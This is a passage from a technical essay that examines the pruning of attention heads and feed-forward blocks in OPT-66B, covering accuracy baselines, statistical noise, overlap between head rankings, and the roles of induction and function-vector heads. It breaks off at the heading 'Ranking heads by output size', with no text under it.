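A feed-forward block has as many weights as 144 attention heads. Removing 10% of the blocks deletes 4.1 billion weights, while removing 10% of the heads deletes 2.2 billion. The figures of 70% of heads and 20% of blocks are therefore not evidence that attention is three or four times as redundant as the feed-forward part of the model.

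Heads and feed-forward blocks also differ in how many directions they can change the hidden state. A head's contribution comes from only 128 numbers per token, so it can vary in at most 128 independent directions. A feed-forward block's contribution comes from 36,864 intermediate numbers, called neurons, and can vary in all 9,216 directions. Deleting a block removes all of its neurons, whether or not they are useful.

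If 70% of the neurons in every feed-forward block were useless, no block would be safe to delete, because each would still contain about 11,000 useful neurons. An experiment that removes only whole blocks would therefore find almost no redundancy. Methods that skip single neurons can find it.

The same thing would happen with attention if the only option were to remove all 72 heads of a layer together. Suppose that the model needs 30% of its heads and that these are scattered at random over the layers. The probability that a given layer contains none of them is

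$$0.7^{72} \approx 7 \times 10^{-12}$$

so in practice every layer would contain some needed heads and none could lose its attention entirely. The model would have exactly as many unnecessary heads as before, but the measured share of removable attention would fall from 70% to zero. The important heads of OPT-66B are not scattered at random, since they cluster in the intermediate layers, so some layers might in fact be able to do without attention. Later researchers deleted whole attention sublayers from Llama models, but Bansal and colleagues did not try this on OPT-66B.

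The gap between heads and feed-forward blocks is smaller when measured in weights instead of units. On zero-shot prompts, removing 60% of the heads or 20% of the blocks lowers accuracy by about 1 point. Those heads contain 13.0 billion weights and those blocks 8.2 billion, so the ratio falls from 3 to 1.6. On PIQA, Winogrande and RTE, the model could lose 19 blocks, which contain 12.9 billion weights, nearly as many as 60% of the heads. Comparing weights still favours attention, because the procedure could choose among 4,608 heads but only 64 blocks, which are larger.

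## What the accuracy figures can and cannot show

Without solved examples in the prompt, OPT-66B averaged 57% accuracy across the 14 tasks, but guessing alone gives 50% on a yes-or-no task. Accuracy can therefore reveal damage from removing heads only on tasks where the intact model did clearly better than guessing.

### The intact model compared with guessing

Bansal and colleagues show their results for single tasks as graphs, but other researchers have published exact scores for the intact OPT-66B. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Deja Vu*, and Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025), in *Polar Sparsity*, measured it as a baseline for methods that speed it up. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) adds zero-shot scores for BoolQ, WiC and WSC, and *BloombergGPT* (2023), which introduces a language model for finance, has one-shot scores for every task except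 WSC. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, give the score for always choosing the most common answer. All figures are percentages:

| Task | Guessing | Most common answer | Zero-shot | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD | varies | 32.5 | – | 82.5 |
| COPA | 50 | 50.0 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| ARC Easy | 25 | – | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | – | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| PIQA | 50 | – | 79.2 | 77.6 |
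| Winogrande | 50 | – | 68.9 | 66.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | – | 30.4 or 42.6 | 58.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 25 | – | 36.9 | 44.5 |
| MultiRC | about 3 | 0.3 | – | 18.8 |
| RTE | 50 | 50.3 | 60.3 or 67.2 | 54.9 |
| BoolQ | 50 | 62.3 | 66.8 | 57.5 |
| WiC | 50 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.5 |
| CB | 33 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 44.6 |
| WSC | 50 | 65.1 | 43.3 | – |

The rates for the most common answer may be a few points off because they come from the test splits, while researchers usually score OPT on the SuperGLUE validation splits. The guessing rate for MultiRC assumes that each question has five options and counts as correct only if all five are judged correctly ($0.5^5 \approx 0.03$). The 12 zero-shot scores average about 57%, like those of Bansal and colleagues. The one-shot scores average 61%, 4 points above theirs, so the prompts or the scoring must have differed.

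On WiC, the intact model does about as well as random guessing. On CB and WSC, it does worse than it would by giving the same answer every time. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that OPT and GPT-3 models score close to what they would get on BoolQ and WSC by always giving the most common answer, and suggested that small shifts in probability might decide those results. They also left WiC and MultiRC out of their averages because the two tasks seemed to favour one model family over the other, but Bansal and colleagues included both.

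Always giving the most common answer on WSC would raise a score of 43.3% by about 22 points and the 14-task average by 1.6 points. The rise on WSC after pruning could therefore come from a change in which answer the model prefers.

The scoring method also affects how much damage a task can reveal. Shrestha and colleagues report 30.4% on OpenBookQA for the intact model, and Liu and colleagues report 42.6%, although both used EleutherAI's testing program without solved examples. The scores probably differ because only one group corrected for answer length. The model could lose only about 5 points from the lower score before it reached the level of guessing, compared with about 18 from the higher one.

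Guessing on all 14 tasks would give an average accuracy of about 35%, assuming ten candidate names per ReCoRD question. When Bansal and colleagues removed half of OPT-66B's feed-forward blocks, its average fell to between 35% and 38%, little better than guessing. The intact model scored about 22 points above guessing with no examples or one, and 24 points above with five. Removing 70% of the attention heads lowered its average by 4 to 7 points, between a fifth and a third of that margin. Removing 60% lowered it by 1 or 2 points, less than a tenth of the margin.

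### How insensitive tasks dilute the average

If accuracy on some tasks cannot fall, the others must account for the whole fall in the average. With $k$ such tasks out of 14,

$$\text{average fall on the other tasks} = \text{fall in the overall average} \times \frac{14}{14-k}$$

In the one-shot scores above, BoolQ, CB, RTE and WiC are all within 5 points of guessing or of the rate for the most common answer. WSC probably is too, since *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* reports 52.9% on it with solved examples in the prompt. If the scores on these five tasks cannot change, a 5-point fall in the 14-task average means an average fall of 7.8 points (5 × 14/9) on the other nine.

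With 70% of the heads removed, the same calculation turns the 7-point loss with one example into 10.9 points, the 6-point loss with five examples into 9.3, and the 4-point loss with none into 6.2. The zero-example figure is less certain because RTE accuracy is 60% or 67% without examples and so has some room to fall. Accuracy on a weak task can also rise by chance or because the model's preferred answer changes, and the other tasks must then have lost even more.

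### How much of a change could be chance

Some of the tasks have very few questions. If a model's accuracy is $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error, which measures the typical error from having only a sample of questions, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With question counts from Wang and colleagues, except for CB, where Zhang and colleagues give 56, the standard errors for OPT-66B are:

| Task | Questions | Standard error in points |
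|---|---|---|
| CB | 56 | 6.5 |
| COPA | 100 | 3.4 |
| WSC | 104 | 4.9 |
| RTE | 278 | 2.9 |
| WiC | 638 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 0.8 |
| ReCoRD | about 10,000 | 0.4 |

Liu and colleagues also tested a version of OPT-66B that uses only about half of its components for any given input. This version scored 0.4285 on CB, compared with 0.3928 for the full model. The 3.6-point gain comes from two more correct answers, 24 instead of 22. On RTE, the version lost 1.4 points, or four questions.

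Zhang and colleagues blamed small validation sets for erratic results on CB, WSC and BoolQ. This is plausible for CB and WSC, but they counted 277 questions for BoolQ, while Wang and colleagues list 3,270. Because 277 is almost exactly the size of the RTE set, Zhang and colleagues may have confused the two. For BoolQ, the better explanation is that the model's accuracy is very close to what it would get by always giving the most common answer.

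*Zeroth-Order Riemannian Optimization on Fixed-Rank Manifolds for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows how large this problem can be in OPT-1.3B, a much smaller model in the same family. The best accuracy after fine-tuning exceeded the accuracy before it by 1.5 standard deviations of sampling noise on ReCoRD, 0.6 on COPA and 0.4 on WiC. The paper concludes that scores on these three tasks "measure noise more than method". OPT-66B does far better on ReCoRD and COPA, so for that model the conclusion applies only to WiC.

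Averaging over 14 tasks reduces the noise. The seven tasks in the table above give the average a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the other seven add little because most of them have many questions. The difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 1 point if the errors were independent, but it is probably smaller here because the intact and pruned models answered the same questions. The losses of 4 to 7 points with 70% of heads removed are therefore too large to be due to chance, though chance could easily explain differences of 1 point at lower levels of removal.

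### Tasks on which the model had room to fall

Tasks on which OPT-66B did little better than guessing cannot explain the whole result, because accuracy held up on most individual tasks and the model scored far above guessing on several of them. It scored 87% on COPA and 79% on PIQA, where guessing gives 50%, and 71% on ARC Easy, where guessing gives 25%.

Bansal and colleagues looked more closely at COPA, Winogrande and ReCoRD without solved examples in the prompt. Removing half of the heads barely changed accuracy on any of the three. The ReCoRD result is especially informative because the intact model scores above 80% on its roughly 10,000 questions, so even a 2-point loss would be clearly distinguishable from chance variation.

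With half of the heads removed, average accuracy had fallen by at most 2 points, allowing for rounding. Even if accuracy on five of the 14 tasks could not change, the other nine would have lost no more than about 3 points on average, so the overall average understates the loss only slightly. OPT-66B could therefore do without half of its heads on the kinds of questions that it answered well. With 70% of the heads removed, the loss on those questions was probably 6 to 11 points.

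### Tests missing from the experiment

Bansal and colleagues measured only accuracy. They report no perplexity, no evaluation of the pruned model's open-ended text, and no results from removing heads in random order.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 10 equally likely tokens. Accuracy changes only when a different answer comes out on top. If the probability of "quack" falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the next-best option stays at 0.2, the model still gets the point, but perplexity would register the loss. Every token in the text counts, so the sample is also much larger than the 56 questions of CB. Shrestha and colleagues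 later measured OPT-66B's perplexity with few heads active, but they chose the heads anew for each input instead of deleting the same ones throughout.

LAMBADA comes closest to such a test in the original experiment. The model has to predict the last word of a passage from its whole vocabulary, so guessing scores almost nothing. Liu and colleagues measured 75% accuracy for the intact model, but LAMBADA is not one of the 14 tasks in the average.

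Having the model write its own answers, instead of rating given ones, would show whether small errors accumulate. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. If every step of a 100-step answer has a 1% chance of going wrong, the whole answer is right about 37% of the time. With a 2% chance per step, that falls to 13%. Arithmetic and code are vulnerable to this, and pruned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models have done worse on both.

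Removing heads in random order would test both the tasks and the importance ranking. If removing a random 60% of the heads had also left average accuracy at 56%, the importance scores would have contributed nothing. Either almost any 40% of the heads would be enough for these tasks, or the tasks would be too insensitive to show a difference. If random removal had reduced accuracy to chance, the flat curve would be evidence that the scores had identified heads the model could do without. One comparison by Bansal and colleagues partly fills this gap. When they used ReCoRD's ranking to remove 70% of the heads, zero-shot accuracy on COPA and Winogrande fell sharply, so these two tasks do respond to the choice of heads.

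### Lost memories in GPT-2-XL

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) ran both a perplexity test and a random control on GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1,200 heads. They wanted to stop models from reproducing passages of their training data, which can leak private or copyrighted text. They also showed that a head can be useless on one measure and important on another.

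Like Nam and colleagues, they learned a gate for every head of the frozen model, in this case by minimising

$$\max(0,\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{gated}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}) + \lambda\sum_{\ell,h}s_{\ell,h}$$

Here $s_{\ell,h}$ is a number between 0 and 1, and the head stays on if this number is above 0.5. The first term is zero as long as the model with gates predicts text at least as well as the original. The second term pushes heads towards being switched off. The gates were fitted on part of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and switched off 729 heads, or 61%. On a separate part of WikiText-103, perplexity improved from 10.08 to 9.16.

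The researchers then gave each model the first 32 tokens of passages that the intact model had memorised and counted how often it produced the next 32 exactly, choosing the most probable token at every step. The intact model reproduced 5,540 passages and the pruned model 473, a reduction of 91.5%. With 50 tokens instead of 32, the count fell from 4,800 to 1,103. WikiText perplexity alone would not have shown that the 729 heads were useful.

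The 91.5% figure exaggerates how much the model forgot. A passage fails if a single token is wrong, so if errors were independent, a model that got 93% of the tokens right would reproduce only about a tenth of the passages. The test set also contained only passages the intact model could reproduce, so the count could not rise. Almost any serious damage to the model prevents exact reproduction. Averaged over five random selections, removing 729 heads reduced the count even further, to 330, and raised perplexity to 146.82.

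The chosen heads affected memorised passages more than other text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured the odds of the most probable next token against the second most probable. On memorised passages, the typical odds fell from about 2,200:1 to about 47:1. On other text from the training data, they fell only from about 7.5:1 to 5.8:1.

Two larger models from EleutherAI's Pythia family behaved similarly. In the 2.8-billion-parameter version, removing 396 of 1,024 heads improved WikiText perplexity from 7.56 to 7.32 and reduced the number of reproduced 32-token passages from 20,000 to 2,875. When the researchers fitted the gates on LAMBADA instead, they got different sets of removable heads in all three models. Part of the perplexity improvement probably comes from adapting the model to Wikipedia text, since the researchers measured each pruned model's predictions only on the benchmark used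 to choose its heads.

Nobody has shown the same loss of exact recall in the pruned OPT-66B, whose heads Bansal and colleagues selected by a different method. Their results could not have revealed it, because none of their 14 tasks required the model to recall a long passage exactly.

### Recalling facts and using the prompt

An earlier paper, *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2024), found that pruning affects some abilities well before others. It compared the recall of facts from training with the use of information in the prompt. The main experiments covered two OPT models, with 13 and 30 billion parameters, and two LLaMA models of similar size. They used SparseGPT, which sets individual weights to zero and adjusts the rest to keep each layer's output close to the original.

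The researchers varied where the answer had to come from. In one test the model answered trivia questions with no supporting text. In others the prompt included a passage containing the answer, or a passage that contradicted what the model had learned in training. In the tests furthest from factual recall, the model had to infer an artificial rule for sorting inputs into classes from solved examples. For each test they looked for the largest share of weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value, for example from 40% to below 38%:

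| Source of the answer | Test | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Training | TriviaQA | 30% |
| Training | WebQuestions | 40% |
| Passage in the prompt | TriviaQA with passages | 50% |
| Passage in the prompt | NaturalQuestions | 60% |
| Passage that contradicts training | DisentQA | 70% |
| Rule inferred from examples | Linear classification | 60% |

In models that were smaller from the start, recall of facts also suffered more from the smaller size than use of the prompt did. An average over tasks of both kinds can hide this difference. The 14 tasks used on OPT-66B include science questions that require knowledge from training, but the correct answer is always among the options. Recognising that answer may be easier than producing it unaided, as TriviaQA requires.

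These thresholds do not carry over to attention heads. Jin and colleagues removed individual weights from both the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer, and about two thirds of the weights in OPT's layers are in the feed-forward part. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro cite research that found that the feed-forward parts store much of a model's factual knowledge, so removing only heads might harm recall less.

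Shrestha and colleagues later used MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, to test the effect of restricting attention heads alone. They let Llama 2 models use only half of the heads in every layer after the first, chosen separately for each input. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 41.8% to 35.6% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 52.1% to 47.3% in the 13-billion-parameter model. On PIQA, neither model lost more than 0.2 points. MMLU tests reasoning as well as recall, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the models lost factual knowledge.

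The researchers went further with OPT-66B, using only 30% of the heads in those layers and skipping part of the feed-forward computation. Its accuracy on MMLU was 26.3% before these changes and 26.4% after. Guessing gives 25%, so the intact model's accuracy had almost no room to fall on MMLU, the test that revealed the damage in Llama 2.

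## Which heads remain, and whether tasks share them

Bansal and colleagues ranked OPT-66B's heads separately for each task, so the 30% that remained after the largest acceptable cut could differ between tasks. One smaller model could perform all 14 tasks if they needed the same 30%. If each task needed an unrelated 30%, only $0.7^{14}$ of the heads (0.7%, or about 31) would be unnecessary for every task.

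### How far the rankings agree

To compare the rankings of two tasks, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation. It equals 1 when both tasks put the heads in the same order, −1 when one order is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when the two are unrelated. For $n$ heads,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of head $i$. Suppose five heads rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one task and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on another. Four of them differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$.

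All 91 pairs of tasks had positive correlations with every prompt type, all statistically significant at the 1% level. With 4,608 heads, even a correlation just above about 0.04 would be significant at that level. ReCoRD generally had the lowest correlations with other tasks. Without solved examples in the prompt, its correlation with both COPA and Winogrande was only 0.13, so its ranks account for 1.7% (0.13 squared) of the variation in the ranks for either task.

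Yet these tasks share most of their important heads. Of the top 30% of heads for ReCoRD (1,383 heads), 71% are also in the top 30% for COPA and 76% are in the top 30% for Winogrande. Two unrelated rankings would share about 30% of their top heads by chance.

Both results can hold because the correlation gives every head equal weight, including the 70% below the cut. Suppose that two tasks share a fraction $q$ of their top 30%, and that the order of the heads is otherwise random both above and below the cut. The correlation is then

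$$\rho \approx 0.9\,(q - 0.3)$$

Even if the important heads overlapped completely, the correlation would be only 0.63. Overlaps of 71% and 76% would give 0.37 and 0.41. The actual correlation is 0.13, so random order among the unimportant heads cannot fully explain it. The rankings must partly run in opposite directions. For instance, heads that matter only for ReCoRD may rank near the bottom for COPA.

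### Pruning with another task's ranking

A more direct test is to delete heads by one task's ranking and measure accuracy on another. Bansal and colleagues did this for COPA, Winogrande and ReCoRD, using each task's own ranking, a ranking pooled over all 14 tasks, and the rankings of the tasks that correlated most and least with it. For ReCoRD without examples, the last two were RTE and OpenBookQA.

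Removing half the heads barely changed accuracy on any of the three tasks, whichever of these rankings the researchers used. This is weak evidence that the tasks share heads without a comparison with random removal. When the researchers removed 70% of the heads, the choice of ranking mattered, and accuracy on both COPA and Winogrande fell sharply with ReCoRD's ranking.

The researchers take the 71% and 76% overlaps as a sign that the heads important for ReCoRD also matter for COPA and Winogrande. But pruning 70% of the heads by ReCoRD's ranking removes about 400 of COPA's top 1,383 heads and about 330 of Winogrande's, which is only 7% to 9% of all the heads in the model. The fall in accuracy shows that the shared heads were not enough, and that the ReCoRD-specific heads did not make up for the deleted ones.

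The fall was less sharp with one solved example in the prompt and disappeared with five. Bansal and colleagues interpret this as the important heads converging across tasks. The examples may also compensate for missing heads by showing what kind of answer to give.

With 70% of heads removed, OPT-66B did better on ReCoRD when the heads were chosen by the pooled ranking than by ReCoRD's own. A task's own ranking is therefore not always the best one for it, perhaps because averaging over 14 tasks cancels some of the error in the individual scores. The pooled ranking averages the raw importance scores, so tasks with larger scores have more influence on it.

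The pooled ranking was also tested on two tasks that had not contributed to it. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, its accuracy was within 1 to 2 points of the accuracy with MathQA's own ranking. This is weak evidence that the pooled ranking transfers if the intact model scores close to guessing on MathQA. On LAMBADA, the pooled ranking did noticeably worse than LAMBADA's own ranking, which had an advantage because it was tested on the same passages used to compute it.

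### Prompts with different numbers of examples

For a single task, the ranking also changes with the number of solved examples in the prompt. The mean correlations over the 14 tasks were:

| Prompts compared | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot and one-shot | 0.39 |
| Zero-shot and five-shot | 0.37 |
| One-shot and five-shot | 0.41 |

The standard deviation across tasks was only about 0.03 here. Bansal and colleagues reasonably describe the overlap as "non-trivial", but the correlations are moderate at best. One ranking accounts for only 14% to 17% of the variation in another, even though the task is the same.

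As the ReCoRD comparison showed, such a correlation reveals little about which heads survive pruning. A value of 0.4 corresponds to an overlap of about 74% in the top 30% if the order is random within the top 30% and within the rest. If the two sets of scores instead follow a joint normal distribution, which spreads the agreement over the whole ranking, the overlap is about 48%. The researchers did not publish the actual overlap for these comparisons. They also did not measure how well a ranking agrees with a second one computed from different questions of the same task and prompt type, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is measurement error and how much comes from the examples.

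### Induction heads

The important heads overlap between tasks. Bansal and colleagues tested one candidate for what these heads do, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, an induction head looks back at "Lovelace" and makes it a more likely continuation.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in language models of any size. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, not as accuracy on a task with solved examples. In nearly all of their models, this difference grew abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4, just as induction heads formed. A difference of 0.4 means the typical probability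 of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

In small models without feed-forward blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this benefit. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and relied instead on correlations and examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model handled lines such as "April lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on the categories of the two words. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. The same head also copied random sequences, so a head that meets the narrow definition can do more than literal copying.

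Bansal and colleagues gave every head in OPT-66B two scores, one for each half of the induction operation. They computed both scores on random tokens, so the model could not rely on phrases it had memorised in training.

The prefix-matching score measures whether a head looks in the right place. The researchers drew a sequence of $L$ different tokens, repeated it four times and ran the model on the result. From the second repeat onwards, they added up the attention that the head gave to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token:

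$$\mathrm{PM}_h = \frac{1}{3L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{4L}\;\sum_{j<i,\;x_j=x_i} a^h_{i,\,j+1}$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $a^h_{i,j+1}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j+1$. In the sequence "7 2 9 7 2 9 …", if a head at the second "7" puts 60% of its attention on the first "2", it contributes 0.6 at that position. The final score averages over 100 sequences, with $L$ from 25 to 223.

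The copying score measures whether a head raises the output probability of the token it attends to. The researchers fed a random sequence without repeated tokens directly through the head and converted its output into probabilities for all tokens in the vocabulary. At each position, they took the probabilities of the tokens up to that point, subtracted their mean and set negative results to zero. The score is the share of the remaining total that belongs to the token with the most attention. For example, if four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, their mean is 0.2, and the remaining values are 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0. A head that attends most to the first token then scores two thirds.

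A head can have a high copying score without being an induction head. For example, a head that always attends to the current token and raises that token's probability would score well without searching for anything.

Few heads in OPT-66B had high prefix-matching scores, all in layer 31 and above. More heads had high copying scores, mostly in layer 41 and above. To relate the scores to importance, the researchers summed each score over all heads and tracked how much of the total was left as they removed heads, least important first. If a score were unrelated to importance, removing 20% of the heads would remove about 20% of its total.

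Removing the least important 20% of heads lowered the prefix-matching total only a little, and the total dropped steeply only after 40% were gone, so the least important heads do little prefix matching. The copying total fell quickly and steadily from the start, so even unimportant heads can copy. Rankings from prompts with examples preserved more of the prefix-matching total than zero-shot rankings did. The prefix-matching total also fell more slowly at first with the rankings for HellaSwag and ReCoRD than with the one for OpenBookQA, which suggests that some tasks depend on induction heads more than others.

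Bansal and colleagues concluded that induction heads in OPT-66B can do more than copy, as Olsson and colleagues had proposed. However, they did not test this by removing the induction heads. Their evidence is that heads with high prefix-matching scores also tend to have high importance scores, but some other ability associated with both scores could explain this.

### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested that possibility in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*. They also considered function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task in the prompt. Adding these outputs to a model's computation can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

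To find these heads, the researchers first recorded each head's average output $\bar{a}^t$ over ordinary prompts for a task $t$, such as giving antonyms. They then shuffled the answers, so that a prompt might contain "hot → short, tall → cold, early →". Finally, they replaced the head's output on the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ with its average from the ordinary prompts and measured how much this helped:

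$$S_{FV}(a|\tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p}\,|\,a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's probability for the correct answer $y$. If the replacement raises the probability of "late" from 0.05 to 0.15, the head scores 0.10 on that prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2% of heads for induction and the top 2% for function vectors did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, and the typical induction head ranked equally high on function-vector score.

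They then removed between 1% and 20% of the heads by mean ablation, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten solved examples in the prompt. Removing the top induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, but in models above 1 billion parameters this difference nearly disappeared when they kept the top 2% of function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially when they kept the top 2% of induction heads, and the gap between the effects of removing the two kinds grew with model size.

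On the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters. Much of the disagreement between the two papers therefore comes from using the same name for two different measures. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same division in three models built to a 3-billion-parameter design. Removing function-vector heads hurt performance with solved examples more, while removing induction heads hurt the loss measure more. Induction heads also mattered more in a model grown during training by duplicating its layers, and in one that ran some layers twice, than in an ordinary model.

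These results do not change the pruning figures for OPT-66B, but they weaken the explanation based on induction heads. The important heads with high prefix-matching scores may matter because they carry information about the task. Yin and Steinhardt cite the OPT-66B paper among studies in which removing induction heads reduced accuracy, but Bansal and colleagues chose which heads to remove by importance and only compared importance with prefix-matching scores.

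Nobody has measured function-vector scores in OPT-66B, which has more than nine times as many parameters as the largest model Yin and Steinhardt tested. The growing gap in their results suggests that function-vector heads would matter more in OPT-66B too, but this inference extrapolates across model families as well as sizes. Their tasks also differ from the 14 in the OPT-66B experiment, and their scores depend on solved examples, which zero-shot prompts lack.

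Two other papers found large effects from removing induction heads, though neither spared the function-vector heads:

- Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer of an ordinarily trained model with 1 billion parameters. Its average score on 19 simple tasks fell by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads.
- Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, removed the top 3% of induction heads from Llama 3 8B and saw large losses on seven classification datasets, including RTE and CB.

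In the OPT-66B paper, Bansal and colleagues suggested adding training objectives that would strengthen prefix matching and copying. Sabry and Belz tested a similar idea by mixing short repeated sequences into the training text. This increased induction activity but did not consistently improve accuracy with solved examples, and on the 19 simple tasks the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best. A head's high induction score therefore does not show that the model needs it.

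Yang and colleagues' results suggest why induction heads might matter less in the OPT-66B tests than in their own. They distinguished heads that direct the model towards the set of possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative", from heads that favour the correct label within that set. Removing the top 3% of the first kind reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and removing induction heads had a similar effect. The OPT-66B tests compared only the answer options given, so the model could not choose anything else. Removing the heads that identify the possible labels might therefore lower its measured accuracy much less.

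### Whether there is one shared core

Bansal and colleagues conclude that "a common task-agnostic subset" of heads is responsible for in-context learning. The best evidence may be the experiment that removed heads and feed-forward blocks together, if it used rankings pooled across tasks, which is not certain. If so, the model kept the same 1,383 heads and 52 blocks for all 14 tasks, and its average accuracy without examples fell by 5 points. But all 14 tasks would then have contributed to the rankings, so a stricter test would pool 13 tasks and measure accuracy on the fourteenth. The results on MathQA and LAMBADA come closest to such a test, and they are mixed.

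The scoring method can also make tasks appear to share heads. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, selected the most important heads and feed-forward blocks for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. With one scoring method, the sets for two different tasks overlapped about as much as equal-sized sets sharing 72% of their members. When two different methods were applied to the same task, the overlap was equivalent to only 37%. The cross-task results for OPT-66B all depend on one gradient score, so some of the agreement may come from that score's bias toward certain heads. The score also doesn't distinguish heads that help from heads that harm. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that, in three Pythia models, some of the heads selected for their sensitivity to the examples in a prompt work against the correct answer.

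Even the components that tasks share may serve general functions that have little to do with in-context learning. Li and Subramani found that removing the components identified for one task hurt a second task about as much as removing the second task's own components. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were feed-forward blocks and only three were attention heads.

Results for heads alone suggest that tasks share a small group of heads, while many others are specialised. Yang and colleagues found that induction heads and the heads that identify the possible labels recur across datasets, while the heads that favour the correct label vary widely. *K-MSHC* (2025) found that the strongest heads for grammar and arithmetic tasks barely overlapped in Gemma-9B. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) examined the heads that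 matter when a model reproduces memorised text. These heads overlapped less between subject areas as models grew, but about 1.4% of the heads in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 mattered in every area.

OPT-66B has therefore not been shown to have a shared core of heads large enough to perform all tasks. Its tasks share many more of their important heads than chance would produce, at least in the two pairs with published overlaps. But when the researchers kept only the top 30% of heads for ReCoRD, accuracy on COPA and Winogrande fell sharply, so heads that work for one task can fail on another.

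## Selecting heads separately for each input in OPT, BLOOM and Llama

Bansal and colleagues deleted a different set of heads for each task. Liu and colleagues objected that keeping a separate model for every task conflicts with the purpose of a general language model. Their alternative, which they call contextual sparsity, keeps all the heads but uses only some of them for each input. They could switch off up to 80% of the heads in OPT models for a given token. Shrestha and colleagues later applied a similar method to both OPT and Llama. The 80% figure is close to the 70% of heads that Bansal and colleagues deleted from OPT-66B, but it is weaker evidence that heads are redundant.

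### Why a skipped head may still be necessary

In a hypothetical model with ten heads, one input needs heads 1, 2 and 3, another needs heads 4, 5 and 6, and a third needs heads 7, 8 and 9. Per-input selection can skip seven heads (70%) every time, while fixed removal can delete only head 10 (10%), because each of the others is needed for one of the inputs.

If a model stays accurate after losing a fixed set of heads, it can also skip that set on every input, so the best per-input selection skips at least as many heads as the best fixed removal. But a model that can skip 80% of its heads on any given input might still need each head for at least one input.

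In OPT's feed-forward blocks, a neuron that the ReLU function has set to zero adds nothing to the output, so skipping it doesn't reduce accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues found that a token activates fewer than 1% of the neurons on average in the early layers of OPT-66B. But when they pooled 10,000 text samples, almost all the neurons in the early layers of OPT models were active for at least one sample, so permanently deleting the neurons that one token leaves at zero would damage the model's performance on other text.

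*Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026) measured how quickly such needs add up in Llama 3.1 8B. It counted channels, each of which is a single input to a weight matrix together with the weights that multiply it. One text used 52% of the weights at each step, two together used 75%, four used 92% and eight used 98.5%. If each text used a random 52%, four would together use $1 - 0.48^4$, or about 95%, and eight would use 99.7%. The texts therefore shared only slightly more channels than they would by chance.

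The evidence for heads is less precise. Liu and colleagues report that the number of heads in use does not grow in proportion to the number of inputs, and suggest that inputs share a group of heavily used heads. But some overlap would occur by chance, since two inputs that each use a random 20% of the heads would together use about 36%, not 40%. Shrestha and colleagues found that over 100,000 tokens in OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, some heads were active much more often than others, although use was fairly even within most layers.

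A head can also be idle on one kind of text and useful on another. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Tianyu Guo and colleagues, which tested three heads of Llama 2 7B on text from Wikipedia and from GitHub, a site for sharing program code. Setting a head's output to zero could change the loss on text from one source but not the other.

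### Ranking heads by output size

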